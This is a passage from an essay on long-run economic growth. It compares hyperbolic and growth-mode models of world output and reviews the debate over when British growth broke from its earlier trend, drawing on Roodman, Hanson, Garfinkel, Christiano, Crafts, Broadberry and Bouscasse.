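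The plain sum also fits more recent growth better. For the 2010s, it implies growth of about 4.5 percent a year, while the CES model implies about 5.4 percent. Growth in Roodman's series was 3.6 percent, or 4.3 percent with De Long's allowance for new goods. A slowdown is therefore a problem for the CES model too, though a much smaller one than for the hyperbola.

Fitting straight lines instead of exponential curves can give another set of dates. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a roughly fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, with the yearly amount increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His dates needn't match Hanson's, because he measures productivity, not world output. He also defines a break differently. At a steady 2 percent growth, the yearly increase doubles every 35 years, so an economy with no break in Hanson's sense would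 need repeated breaks in Philippon's.

### A chart without dates

Hanson plots output against years before 2050, a reference date he calls somewhat arbitrary. He also plots the growth rate against the level of output, which avoids dates. In this second chart, each interval between two estimates is a horizontal line whose height shows the growth rate and whose length shows the rise in output.

An exponential is a flat line on this chart and a hyperbola is a rising one, as on the similar population chart by Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues. If both axes are logarithmic, the hyperbola is a straight line whose slope equals the scale effect B. A sequence of exponential modes looks like a staircase, with a flat step for each mode. The chart therefore doesn't favor any of the competing histories, whereas a log-log plot against time requires assuming the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite.

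Hanson sees rough steps in his data and suggests that a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work at all. Each step up would then begin when the economy became large enough. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode. Either explanation would account for why people didn't switch to faster growth thousands of years earlier.

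Growth rates are noisier than levels, and the rises between steps on the chart can look hyperbolic. In the example with doubling times of 860 and 58 years, total output grows about twelvefold and the growth rate rises almost sixfold as the fast mode goes from 10 to 90 percent of output. The average slope over that stretch is about 0.7, not far from Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for all of history. Only the flat steps can show that the process is a sequence of modes, and the farming step depends on the doubtful estimates for ancient and medieval output.

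### Objections and replies

The main complaint about Hanson's models is that they have many adjustable parameters. A sum of four exponentials has eight, a size and a growth rate for each mode. The CES model also has eight, with three sizes, three rates and two powers. Von Foerster's hyperbola had three. Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so an error of 1.8 percent against 10 percent doesn't settle which description is better.

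In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Paul Christiano describes fitting pairs of exponentials to simulated economies whose growth accelerated smoothly but randomly. The fits looked fine even though the simulations had no change of regime. He also thinks three exponentials fit the world data terribly after 1500, the period with the best estimates. Hanson's own result supports this, since he had to add either a fourth exponential or an adjustable power to make the industrial transition slow enough.

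Ben Garfinkel replies that growth needn't follow a neat formula during a change of regime. Industry reached different countries at different times, and crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, probably raised population in Europe and Asia separately after 1500. He also doesn't insist that growth was exponential within each era. It might have slowed until some breakthrough revived it, or fluctuated below a ceiling that rose when the era ended. He finds the ceiling the most likely alternative to a hyperbola. These are reasonable defences of the idea that regimes changed, but they remove most of what made Hanson's version testable, because almost any series of growth rates could have fluctuated below a ceiling.

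Commenting on the same essay, Roodman also objects that Hanson doesn't set out a statistical model of the errors, so nobody can calculate how improbable the data would be if his account were true. Hanson himself finds fluctuations in output lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years that his models leave out, so the errors aren't independent. Roodman also knows of no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. Each of Hanson's modes follows a simple equation with a constant growth rate, but his formula includes all the modes from the start and doesn't generate new ones. The idea of a minimum scale could fill this gap, though Hanson doesn't turn it into an equation. Roodman still accepts that episodes may be the best description of how growth accelerated.

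There have also been very few transitions. Hanson identifies two in world output. He adds the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as a possible earlier mode, but admits that this is not obviously growth in output. Two transitions suggest a pattern, which Hanson uses to forecast another, much faster mode, but they are too few to tell whether the pattern is a law or a coincidence.

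A defender of growth modes has sketched a version with only five parameters, however many modes there are. It draws each mode's size and speed at random instead of choosing them separately. One parameter sets the average number of doublings in a mode, and two describe how many times faster each new mode is than the last. A fourth sets how much growth varies from year to year, and a fifth sets how smooth the transitions are. This version could be compared more fairly with a hyperbola that also allows for random shocks, and it would supply the missing rule for new modes. But there is very little historical evidence for setting the parameters. For the two that describe the jump in speed, Hanson's CES model gives only two observations: farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming.

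## Testing whether the nineteenth century broke the earlier trend

People who think growth followed one smooth curve can treat the Industrial Revolution as a random fluctuation around it, and people who believe in growth modes can do the same with any century whose growth doesn't match its mode. Judging either claim requires knowing how large the fluctuations should be and whether one fast century makes another more likely. Roodman built a model of world output that specifies both. Under its assumptions, nineteenth-century growth was too fast for chance to be a good explanation.

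### Why the errors matter

A curve drawn through historical data leaves an error at each date:

output = curve + error

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman points out that any curve, even the profile of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if the errors can be anything, because the errors account for every gap between the curve and the data. A fit is evidence only if the researcher specifies how the errors should behave. Researchers usually assume that errors average zero, come from a single probability distribution and are independent, so that knowing one error doesn't help to predict the next.

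If the curve is wrong, its errors tend not to be independent of each other. Roodman's example is an S-shaped curve that goes flat in 1950 while the population keeps growing, so every later population figure lies above the curve. Each error might be too small to reveal the problem, but ten positive errors in a row would occur only about once in a thousand tries if errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

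Errors in growth also affect later growth. If larger economies grow faster, a plague that kills a third of the population also slows growth for generations afterwards. Kremer's regression leaves this out, because it attaches a separate error to the average growth rate in each period. Roodman shows that this approach is inconsistent. If the regression holds for five-year periods, a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five, and growth over all ten years no longer follows the same regression applied to ten-year periods. That is a problem for data like Kremer's, whose periods range from about a decade to hundreds of thousands of years. Even so, Roodman considers Kremer's the only earlier paper he has found that properly specifies and checks its errors.

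### A growth equation with random shocks

Roodman's model starts from the hyperbola and adds two terms:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and s × Y^B is the part of growth that rises with the size of the economy. The constant δ, which is negative in the fitted model, represents steady losses, such as tools wearing out and people forgetting techniques.

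The shocks arrive continuously instead of once per period. Handling them takes stochastic calculus, the branch of calculus that deals with randomness, which economists also use to price financial options. In that notation the model is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

where dt is an instant of time and dW is the change in a random walk during that instant. Changes in the walk over separate periods are independent of one another, and their variance equals the length of the period in years. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks. A bad shock lowers Y, and because growth depends on Y, the economy then grows more slowly until it makes up the lost ground.

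Roodman estimates the four constants by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed levels of output most probable, each given the one before. He gives the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the newest because they are so uncertain. For data from 10,000 BCE onwards, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A version with constant exponential growth fits far worse, and a formal test decisively rejects it.

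The other constants determine how much growth varies at random in the model. In 1700, with world output at $397 billion, they give expected growth of 0.40 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. Over 120 years the good and bad years largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of average annual growth is only about 0.2 points.

This form of the shocks is partly a convenience, because it turns the equation into one that economists already use for interest rates, with an exact formula for the range of outcomes after any number of years. The same model can therefore handle a gap of 5,000 years at the start of the series and one of nine years at the end. When Roodman tested the method on simulated histories with a known B, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a method like Kremer's. But because B controls how both growth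 and shocks rise with size, the model may get the amount of randomness wrong.

Roodman plots twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. In one, output goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations. This is limited evidence against a break, because Roodman estimated the model from the same series, and the simulations spread so widely that a path could stay near the middle and still contain a sharp break.

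The technical paper is dated June 2020, but Roodman did not post it to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. Its data end in 2019.

### Forecasting the nineteenth century

A fairer test fits the model only to data from before the Industrial Revolution. Roodman used data up to 1700, then simulated growth from 1700 to 1820 many times, allowing for random shocks and uncertainty about the model's constants. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of the simulations.

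He repeated the exercise for fourteen dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only the earlier data. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those predictions already included the fast growth up to 1820 and 1870, respectively. The four results since 1990 were low because growth was slower than the model had predicted.

In his later comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the 1820 result, which seems weaker than the 95th percentile. He doesn't explain the figure, but it is probably two-sided, adding the roughly 5 percent of simulations that end above the real output to another 5 percent that end equally far out at the low end.

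The 1820 result alone is weak evidence against the model. If the model were correct, each of the fourteen results would have a 5 percent chance of landing above the 95th percentile, so the chance of at least one doing so would be about 50 percent. Three consecutive results above the 90th percentile are much less likely to occur by chance. The probability is one in a thousand for three dates chosen in advance, and about 1 percent for such a run anywhere among the fourteen results. The one-in-a-thousand figure is arguably fairer, because historians singled out these dates long before Roodman ran the test.

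One bad estimate is also less likely to explain a run of high results, because an error in a single figure tends to produce a high result followed by a low one. A flaw in the ancient data could still push all three results up, because every forecast relies on those data, although later forecasts rely on them less as better figures accumulate.

Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which follows if shocks are independent, as his model assumes. Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, thinks they aren't. He expects an unusually slow doubling of output to be followed by another slow one, and a fast doubling by another fast one. If shocks persist in this way, three high results in a row are less surprising. The test is therefore strong evidence against a hyperbola with independent shocks, but it can't show whether the hyperbola or the independence assumption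 is wrong.

The result changes when the model uses the constants that Roodman estimated from the whole series. Starting from the 1700 figure, its central forecast for 1820 is about $640 billion, which puts the actual figure around the 66th percentile. The 1870 figure is around the 74th. Only the 1913 figure stands out, at $2.8 trillion against a forecast of about $1.5 trillion, near the 98th percentile. Fitting a curve to all of history and then testing whether the Industrial Revolution lies on it is partly circular, because including the industrial era in the data makes the curve steeper, which makes the early part of that era look normal.

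Even so, the hindsight fit fails a test of its errors. If the model were right, the percentiles at which the observations fall would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. They pass the test for even spread, though with only 35 observations that test may lack power. But they fail the test for independence, with a p-value of 0.007. The percentiles rise from 1820 to 1913 and fall without interruption from 1960 onwards. For 2019, the central forecast based on the 2010 figure is about $94 trillion, compared with actual output of $73.6 trillion.

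### How the choice of data changes the fit

Roodman fits the model to four versions of the series, two starting in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses one figure per decade, plus one for 2019. The table shows the scale effect, the median date at which output becomes infinite in simulations starting from 2019, and the chance that output never becomes infinite in simulations starting from the first date in the series.

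| Data | B | Median date of infinity | Chance of never reaching it, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | Almost zero |

Switching from annual to ten-yearly data raises B by a little over 0.1. Roodman suspects that annual data bias B downwards. After an unusually good year, output often returns towards its trend, so high output comes just before slow growth. This is a business-cycle effect, but in a model of all history it looks like evidence that larger economies grow more slowly. Using one figure per decade removes much of this effect.

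Roodman mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, because language probably changed how ideas spread. Before people could talk, a better way of making a hand axe might have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. Including the million-year data also means relying on three very rough estimates, which raise B by a little under 0.1.

The last column varies so much because of depreciation. Below a certain size, an economy in the model loses more each year than it gains, so it tends to shrink. In the first version that threshold is $77 million, and the series starts below it, at $50 million. When Roodman ran 99 simulations from that point, only one achieved lasting growth. In his preferred version the threshold is $69 million and the series starts at $1.6 billion, so growth almost always takes off eventually. Because the chance of lasting growth is 2 percent in one version and close to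 certainty in another, the model isn't a reliable guide to whether an industrial revolution had to happen.

The estimates also depend on when the data end. If the preferred series stops in 2000 instead of 2019, B rises to 0.60 and the median date of infinity is 2031, sixteen years earlier. The predicted date has therefore moved later almost as fast as time has passed, as it would if growth had stopped accelerating.

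In all four versions, B is well above zero, and the test rejects constant exponential growth. The choice of data changes how fast growth accelerates in the model, but all four versions fail the check that departures from the curve are independent shocks.

The model does much worse on income per person. Fitted to world income per person since 10,000 BCE, it gives a B of 1.7, and in the median simulation income becomes infinite around 6800 BCE. One equation cannot easily produce thousands of years of flat incomes followed by a steep rise. Roodman expected this because he designed the model for total output, which can be invested to raise later output, while income per person is not itself invested.

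### Why the revolution can look on trend

On AI Impacts' crude log-log chart of doubling time against GWP, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. This seems to contradict Roodman's forecasting test. Reconstructing the chart shows how an informal look at the data and a formal test can disagree.

On such a chart, a hyperbola appears as a straight line sloping down. The table compares doubling times in Roodman's series with those on his preferred curve. The curve's doubling times are calculated from output midway through each period on a logarithmic scale.

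| Period | Doubling time in the series | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE to 1 | 950 years | 1,240 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 1,630 years | 380 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 420 years | 270 years |
| 1500 to 1700 | 370 years | 190 years |
| 1700 to 1820 | 130 years | 150 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 80 years | 110 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | 33 years | 76 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 14 years | 28 years |
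| 2010 to 2019 | 20 years | 11 years |

The years from 1700 to 1870 lie closer to the curve than any other period in the table except the one before the year 1. On this evidence alone, the start of the Industrial Revolution looks like part of the longer curve rather than a break from it. The largest departure from the curve is in the first millennium, when output took over four times as long to double as the curve implies.

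The order of the gaps matters more than their size. Growth was slower than the curve for the seventeen centuries before 1700, then faster in most periods from 1700 until at least 1970. The curve passes close to the data in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries because it runs between a slow era and a fast one. A curve fitted only to the data up to 1700 would be flatter, which is why the 1820 figure is high in Roodman's forecasting test.

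As on Roodman's log-log chart, the scale also makes large gaps look small. Between 1870 and 1913, output doubled more than twice as fast as the curve implies. This gap takes up only about an eighth of the chart's height because the chart covers the period before 5000 BCE, when output took about 15,000 years to double.

### One-off transition or noisy acceleration?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel compares two explanations for the rise in growth: a hyperbolic trend that lasted from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution. He leans towards the transition, while Christiano leans towards continuous acceleration with a lot of noise. Their exchange in the comments is the most detailed debate about the two explanations.

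Garfinkel's main statistical point is that a positive B doesn't favour either of them. He fitted

population growth rate = a × P^b

where P is population, to data starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later figures one at a time. The exponent b did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes constant exponential growth at zero and comes close to Roodman's 0.55 at the other end. Giving more weight to longer periods made b significantly positive earlier, but mainly because of a single period, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that period, the result again depended on data from about the time of the Industrial Revolution.

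A single jump in growth can also make the regression's b significantly above zero. Garfinkel notes that this would happen if growth had been zero before 1700 and a steady 2 percent a year afterwards, because growth would be higher when population was higher. Rejecting constant growth over the whole of history therefore doesn't rule out either of his explanations.

Roodman objects that this overlooks the errors. A hyperbola fitted to a single jump would leave long runs of errors in the same direction, and Kremer checked for such patterns. The objection is sound, but it also counts against Roodman's own curve, because the errors in his preferred fit show this kind of pattern.

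Because the early data are so poor, the conclusion depends heavily on which explanation seems more plausible before anyone looks at them. Christiano thinks continuous acceleration is the more plausible starting assumption. He thinks people take sudden revolutions seriously mainly because of a folk sense that farming and industry were discrete changes. He says Garfinkel can't rely on that folk sense to propose sudden revolutions and then dismiss early population figures for resting on the same sort of guesswork.

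Garfinkel calls this a fair point but gives historians' accounts more credit because they draw on much more than estimates of world output, although historians disagree about a great deal. He also notes that modern countries of similar size can grow at very different rates. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea. So something other than size can hold an economy back, and removing it can make growth surge. He also distrusts hyperbolas in general. A hyperbola is often the simplest formula that fits a quantity whose growth rate has recently risen, but he expects the usual explanation to be a change of phase.

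The Korean example shows that barriers can matter in one country. For barriers to explain a change in world growth, they would have to fall in many places, or in one place that then became large. Christiano suggests something like the second case, in which a small, fast-growing group gradually comes to dominate the total, much like a new mode in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Growth could then break sharply in Britain while world output changed gradually, so the two men may disagree more about which scale to use than about what happened.

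#### Counting parameters

Christiano also argues that a model with more adjustable parameters should be penalized before it is compared with the data, because its probability is divided among more specific versions. This applies even if a sequence of three exponentials is as likely as a hyperbola overall. If each parameter has ten plausible values, a model with four parameters has 10,000 versions and one with six has a million. The best version of the larger model must then make the data a hundred times more probable than the best version of the smaller model does for the two to end up equally likely.

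Another commenter finds the argument only mildly persuasive, because what people know about similar systems could easily outweigh a difference in complexity. The handicap for extra parameters also depends on which model is compared with Roodman's, which has four. It is substantial for Hanson's models, which have eight. It is small for the explanation Garfinkel prefers, a one-off transition, which needs five: a slow rate, a fast rate, a date, a duration and a size for the random shocks. The run of errors in Roodman's model could plausibly make up for that difference.

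#### Can data after 1500 decide?

Christiano gives a lot of weight to the period since 1500, for which the data are better and clearly show acceleration. He also thinks that growth rates change faster when output is growing faster, so it makes sense to measure history in doublings of output instead of years. In Roodman's series, output doubled about eight times in the five centuries since 1500, slightly more times than in the previous 11,500 years.

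Garfinkel replies that both explanations predict acceleration after 1500. If a transition took a few hundred years, growth would rise throughout it. He also distrusts the details of the curve, since population figures for much of the world are guesses until quite recently. As he recalls, even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by as much as 15 percent. To tell the explanations apart, he would look at whether growth was already rising before the Industrial Revolution, but he trusts the data from that period least.

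Acceleration alone can't settle whether the Industrial Revolution was a break. The amount of acceleration is more informative. In Roodman's test, growth from 1700 to 1913 was faster than earlier history implied, and growth since 1990 has been slower than a hyperbola implies. A transition that began around 1700 and ended in the twentieth century would produce both departures. Christiano accepts that the recent slowdown is one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, though he notes that Hanson's version of the alternative doesn't predict it either.

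#### Was China on the same path?

If growth depended mainly on size, it seems odd that industrialization began in Britain. Garfinkel points out that China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, yet historians generally think its technology hardly progressed during the same period.

Christiano treats Britain's lead as noise, because the timing of a takeoff in Roodman's model can easily vary by 500 years, and a gap of a century or two between Europe and China is small by comparison. In the figures he consulted, China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which he initially took as a sign that China might have industrialized soon after Europe.

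Garfinkel answers that the population surge had other causes. Potatoes and maize from the Americas grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat, and trade expanded. He cites estimates from a history of the Chinese economy that the industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. More people were producing more food, but there was little sign of the innovation that the theory behind the hyperbola requires.

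Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip. He still thought China might well have begun innovating and growing quickly again within 500 years or, failing that, within another 500. That may be true, but a theory that allows for delays of a thousand years can't explain why growth took off when it did, which is most of what historians of the Industrial Revolution want to know.

#### Acceleration in episodes

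Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but was open to a less smooth history. He had started with the hyperbola partly because adding randomness to even a simple model was hard. He then used the model to test whether the apparent episodes could be noise around a long acceleration. "Within the particular structure of my model, the answer was no", he wrote. He also put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are over.

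Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, described in the discussion how separate improvements could add up to a fairly smooth curve. A new technology such as the tractor brings large gains to the first farms that adopt it, smaller gains to later adopters, and no further gains once every suitable farm has one. Total growth looks steady or accelerating when such improvements arrive close together and stagnates when they are far apart. Each improvement's effect also depends on the size of the industry. A brilliant advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely changed total output, because nearly everyone worked in farming. A break in technology can therefore come well before any break in output, and it may be visible only in the records of particular industries.

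## The British record at close range

British records can fill the gap between 1700 and 1820 in the world figures. Annual estimates of output go back to 1270, and wage and price records go back further. Economic historians who have searched these series for the start of modern growth have proposed dates from 1582 to 1853. They disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because their methods tend to give different dates.

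### From take-off to gradual acceleration

In the 1960s, the standard view was that British growth had taken off sharply. T. S. Ashton's 1948 history had described a wave of inventions that transformed Britain within a lifetime. Walt Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) then made Britain the model for a short burst of industrialisation that other countries would repeat. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's national figures seemed to fit this view. According to Pereira's *Localized or Generalized Growth?* (2010), they estimated that growth in output and industry rose from under 1 percent a year to 3.4 percent in the 1780s.

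Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these estimates in the 1980s, first separately and then together in a 1992 paper. The table compares their joint figures with Deane and Cole's.

| Estimate | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole, output and industry | Under 1% before the 1780s | 3.4% in the 1780s |
| Crafts and Harley, total output | 0.6% before 1780 | 1.4% from 1780 to 1800, 1.9% from 1800 to 1830 |
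| Crafts and Harley, industrial output | 1.5% from 1770 to 1815 | 3.0% from 1815 to 1841 |
| Crafts and Harley, productivity | 0.1% before 1800 | 0.3% from 1800 to 1830 |

Productivity here means total factor productivity, which Clark calls efficiency.

Much of the disagreement is about how to weight industries. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by about 2,200 percent and iron output by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. Walther Hoffmann, who compiled an earlier index of British industry, had no data for some trades and assumed they grew at the average rate of the rest. Harley pointed out that this assumption doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron, from 6 to 12 percent each.

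A rough calculation shows the effect of the weights. Over those 45 years, cotton grew by about 7 percent a year and iron by 3.3 percent. If all other industries doubled their output, they grew by 1.5 percent a year. Averaging these rates gives industrial growth of 2.0 percent a year with the lower weights and 2.4 percent with the higher ones. Crafts, Leybourne and Mills (1989), in *Trends and Cycles in British Industrial Production, 1700–1913*, built a new index, separated its trend from its cycles, and arrived at a still lower figure of 1.4 percent for 1770 to 1815.

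Critics thought the revision had gone too far. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson complained that it left out pottery, glass and chemicals, all of which changed quickly, and assumed that services grew no faster than industry. Peter Temin noted that Britain also exported soap, paper and woollen goods, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had improved. Harley and Crafts replied with a trade model in which a growing population has to import food and pays for it by exporting many kinds of goods, including some from industries that have not become more efficient.

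Crafts and Harley's lower figures show a smaller and more gradual acceleration, but still a large one. Growth in total output more than doubled around 1780 and had tripled by the early nineteenth century.

### Output since 1270

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, the most ambitious reconstruction so far. They estimated the annual output of agriculture, industry and services and added the three together to get gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output. The figures cover England until 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

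Crafts and Mills (2016) report in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* that, on these estimates, output per person grew by about 0.2 percent a year on average over the five centuries before the Industrial Revolution, enough to multiply it by 2.7. Much of that growth came in two episodes. The first followed the Black Death, which killed nearly half the population and left the survivors with more land each. Output per person rose from £6.07 in the early fourteenth century to £8.26 in the 1550s, in 1700 prices. The second began in the later seventeenth century, and by 1700 the English figure was £12.68. Britain kept these gains, whereas in a simple Malthusian economy population growth would have cancelled them.

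Clark's estimates are very different. He worked from incomes instead of output, and found that people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no better off than their ancestors four hundred years earlier. His productivity series, which starts in 1209, uses the prices of labour, land and capital. If wages, rents and returns on capital all rise faster than the price of goods, the same workers, fields and tools must be producing more. Clark therefore measured productivity growth as a weighted average of the changes in wages, rents and returns relative to the price of goods.

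By this measure, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. That is hard to believe, because England had by then built railways and steam-powered mills. Clark himself wrote that the fluctuations before industrialisation, if real, were "quite inexplicable". The best-known version of the series, from 2010, also contained an error that made productivity appear to fall by about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550. Clark has since corrected the error, but the long-run result remains.

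In both reconstructions, growth starts before the Industrial Revolution. Clark's figures for income per person begin to rise slowly around 1600, and Broadberry's begin a sustained rise a few decades later.

### Working back from wages and population

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to establish when productivity growth began. It relies mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for this period. The wages are Clark's figures for unskilled building workers. The population figures from 1540 come from a reconstruction by E. A. Wrigley and colleagues, and the earlier ones come from Clark's records of villages and manors.

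The method starts from the idea that extra workers on a fixed amount of land each add less to output, so a larger population means lower wages unless productivity rises. In logarithms,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α says how strongly population pushes wages down. The Black Death provides a way to measure it, because the plague changed the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent with no change in productivity.

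With α known, any change in wages that population can't explain counts as a change in productivity. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which could not have happened without higher productivity.

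Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. Their estimate of how fast it grew afterwards depends on what the model includes.

| Model | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1810 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 4% | 19% |
| Also includes capital | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets land become less important | 2% | 5% |

The last row is their preferred version. Its 95 percent ranges are 1 to 4 percent for the earlier period and 3 to 8 percent for the later one, which overlap slightly. If people also worked more days each year, as some evidence suggests, the central estimates rise to 3 and 6 percent.

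The start date is less certain than the headline of 1600 suggests. Although 1600 is the most likely single date, the chance of a break in the simplest model is 59 percent before 1640 and 73 percent before 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the 1810 break in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution and estimated only the earlier date from the data. Every version of their work has growth beginning in 1600, but the size of the later break has shrunk with revision. An earlier version, Bouscasse and colleagues (2023), reported growth of 3 percent a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The abstract of a still earlier version, which Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces, gave 4 percent a decade until 1810 and then "a rapid acceleration".

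#### Where the missing break went

The third row of the table explains most of the extra growth by a change in how the economy used land, but it does not make the Industrial Revolution any smaller. Before steam power, most energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed fields or forests. Coal removed the limit that land had set on energy. In the preferred model, a 1 percent increase in land raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760 but by only 0.29 percent in 1860.

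Whether this model shows a break depends on the measure. Productivity accelerates modestly after 1810, but the way land, labour and capital combine to produce output changes after 1760, which is close to what this literature means by a regime change.

The effect on wages is considerable. In a Malthusian economy with growing productivity, wages rise until population grows fast enough to hold them steady. Bouscasse and colleagues show that they settle at

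log wage = μ / (α × γ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is now the importance of land in production, and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. Take the preferred growth rates and land figures, and the higher of their two estimates of γ, which is 0.09. Before industrialisation, wages would level off at about 1.5 times what they would be with no productivity growth. With the figures for the mid-nineteenth century, they would level off at nearly seven times that amount. The formula is the same in both cases, but the ceiling has become so high that it hardly matters.

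One weakness is that the model holds land's importance constant until 1760, because good data on capital start only then. Energy figures in the same paper suggest that land's importance began to fall earlier. Coal supplied about 11 percent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 50 percent in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850. Some of the model's estimated productivity growth in the seventeenth century may therefore be an early part of the shift away from land.

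Wages alone would have been a poor guide to productivity, because real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity was rising. Economists call this period Engels' pause. Friedrich Engels thought that the owners of capital had taken the gains, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that rapid population growth held wages down. Average wages also don't show what happened in particular trades. The spinning jenny made yarn cheaper and raised weavers' wages, but, as the IMF (2025) recounts, the mechanisation of weaving later ruined the hand-loom weavers whom Engels saw in Manchester.

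### How to look for a break

A structural-break test looks for the date at which a series changed course. With data from 1700 to 1900, for example, the test first fits a straight line to the logarithm of output, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. It then lets the line change at one date, measures how much closer the line comes to the data, and repeats this for every other possible date. The date with the largest improvement is the candidate. An extra bend always improves the fit a little, and choosing the best of two hundred dates improves it more, so the researcher accepts the break only if the improvement is larger than the best date would usually give in a random series with no break.

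Rejecting a single straight line does not show that growth changed suddenly. An economy's growth rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points every year, from 0.5 percent in 1700 to 2.5 percent in 1900. The test would still report a break, because a straight line fits this steady acceleration badly. Since the curve bends evenly, a single bend fits best in the middle of the sample, in 1800. If the acceleration continued and the sample ran from 1750 to 1950, the test would date the break to 1850.

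Limiting the number of breaks also affects their estimated dates. If growth changed in 1700 and again in 1820, a test that allows one break may place it at a date in between, when growth did not change. Researchers can avoid this by allowing more breaks or splitting the sample, but then they have to decide how many breaks to allow or where to split the sample.

Pereira split the data into two periods, 1750 to 1800 and 1800 to 1850. In the earlier period, thirteen of the fifteen industries he lists have a break. Trend growth rose from 3.1 to 7.9 percent a year in cotton yarn after 1781 and from 1.7 to 8.1 percent in iron after 1790. It also rose from 0.6 to 1.6 percent in woollen cloth and from 1.2 to 2.4 percent in linens. Pereira concludes that growth was not confined to cotton and iron.

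The results for wool and linen support him, but some of the others are weak. Growth in paper rose only from 1.4 to 1.7 percent. The breaks in sugar and malt come in 1797 and 1798, so the new "trends" rest on the two or three years of data left in the sample period.

Pereira's tests of total industry also depend on the choice of index. In Hoffmann's figures, growth rises from 1.0 to 3.4 percent after 1780, while in one of Crafts and Harley's indexes it rises from 0.7 to 1.7 percent after 1773. The 1773 break is only two years from the middle of the window, where the test would also have placed a break if growth had accelerated steadily. But another Crafts–Harley index also breaks in 1773, in a test whose baseline already allows for steady acceleration. This result is better evidence that something changed in the 1770s, though it is less statistically secure.

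### Breaks over six centuries

Crafts and Mills looked for breaks in Broadberry's series, which they extended to 1913 with Charles Feinstein's national accounts. They fitted straight trend lines between breaks and treated the Black Death as a one-off jump.

| Series | Breaks after the Black Death | Trend growth per year in each period |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03%, 0.84%, 0.27%, 1.03% |
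| Industrial output per person | 1663, 1822 | 0.15%, 0.63%, 1.62% |
| Total GDP | 1476, 1781 | −0.15%, 0.60%, 2.04% |
| Total industrial output | 1446, 1781 | −0.34%, 0.67%, 2.66% |

Total output breaks in 1781, within the conventional dates of the Industrial Revolution, but output per person doesn't break until 1822. Population grew fast in between and absorbed much of the extra output. A historian who studies total output and one who studies living standards can therefore use the same data and date the break forty years apart.

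The first row shows that growth in output per person rose by 0.81 percentage points in 1663 and by 0.76 points in 1822, so the earlier break was slightly larger. But the fast growth after 1663 lasted only 44 years. The nineteenth-century break stands out because growth stayed high afterward, which nobody could have known in the 1820s.

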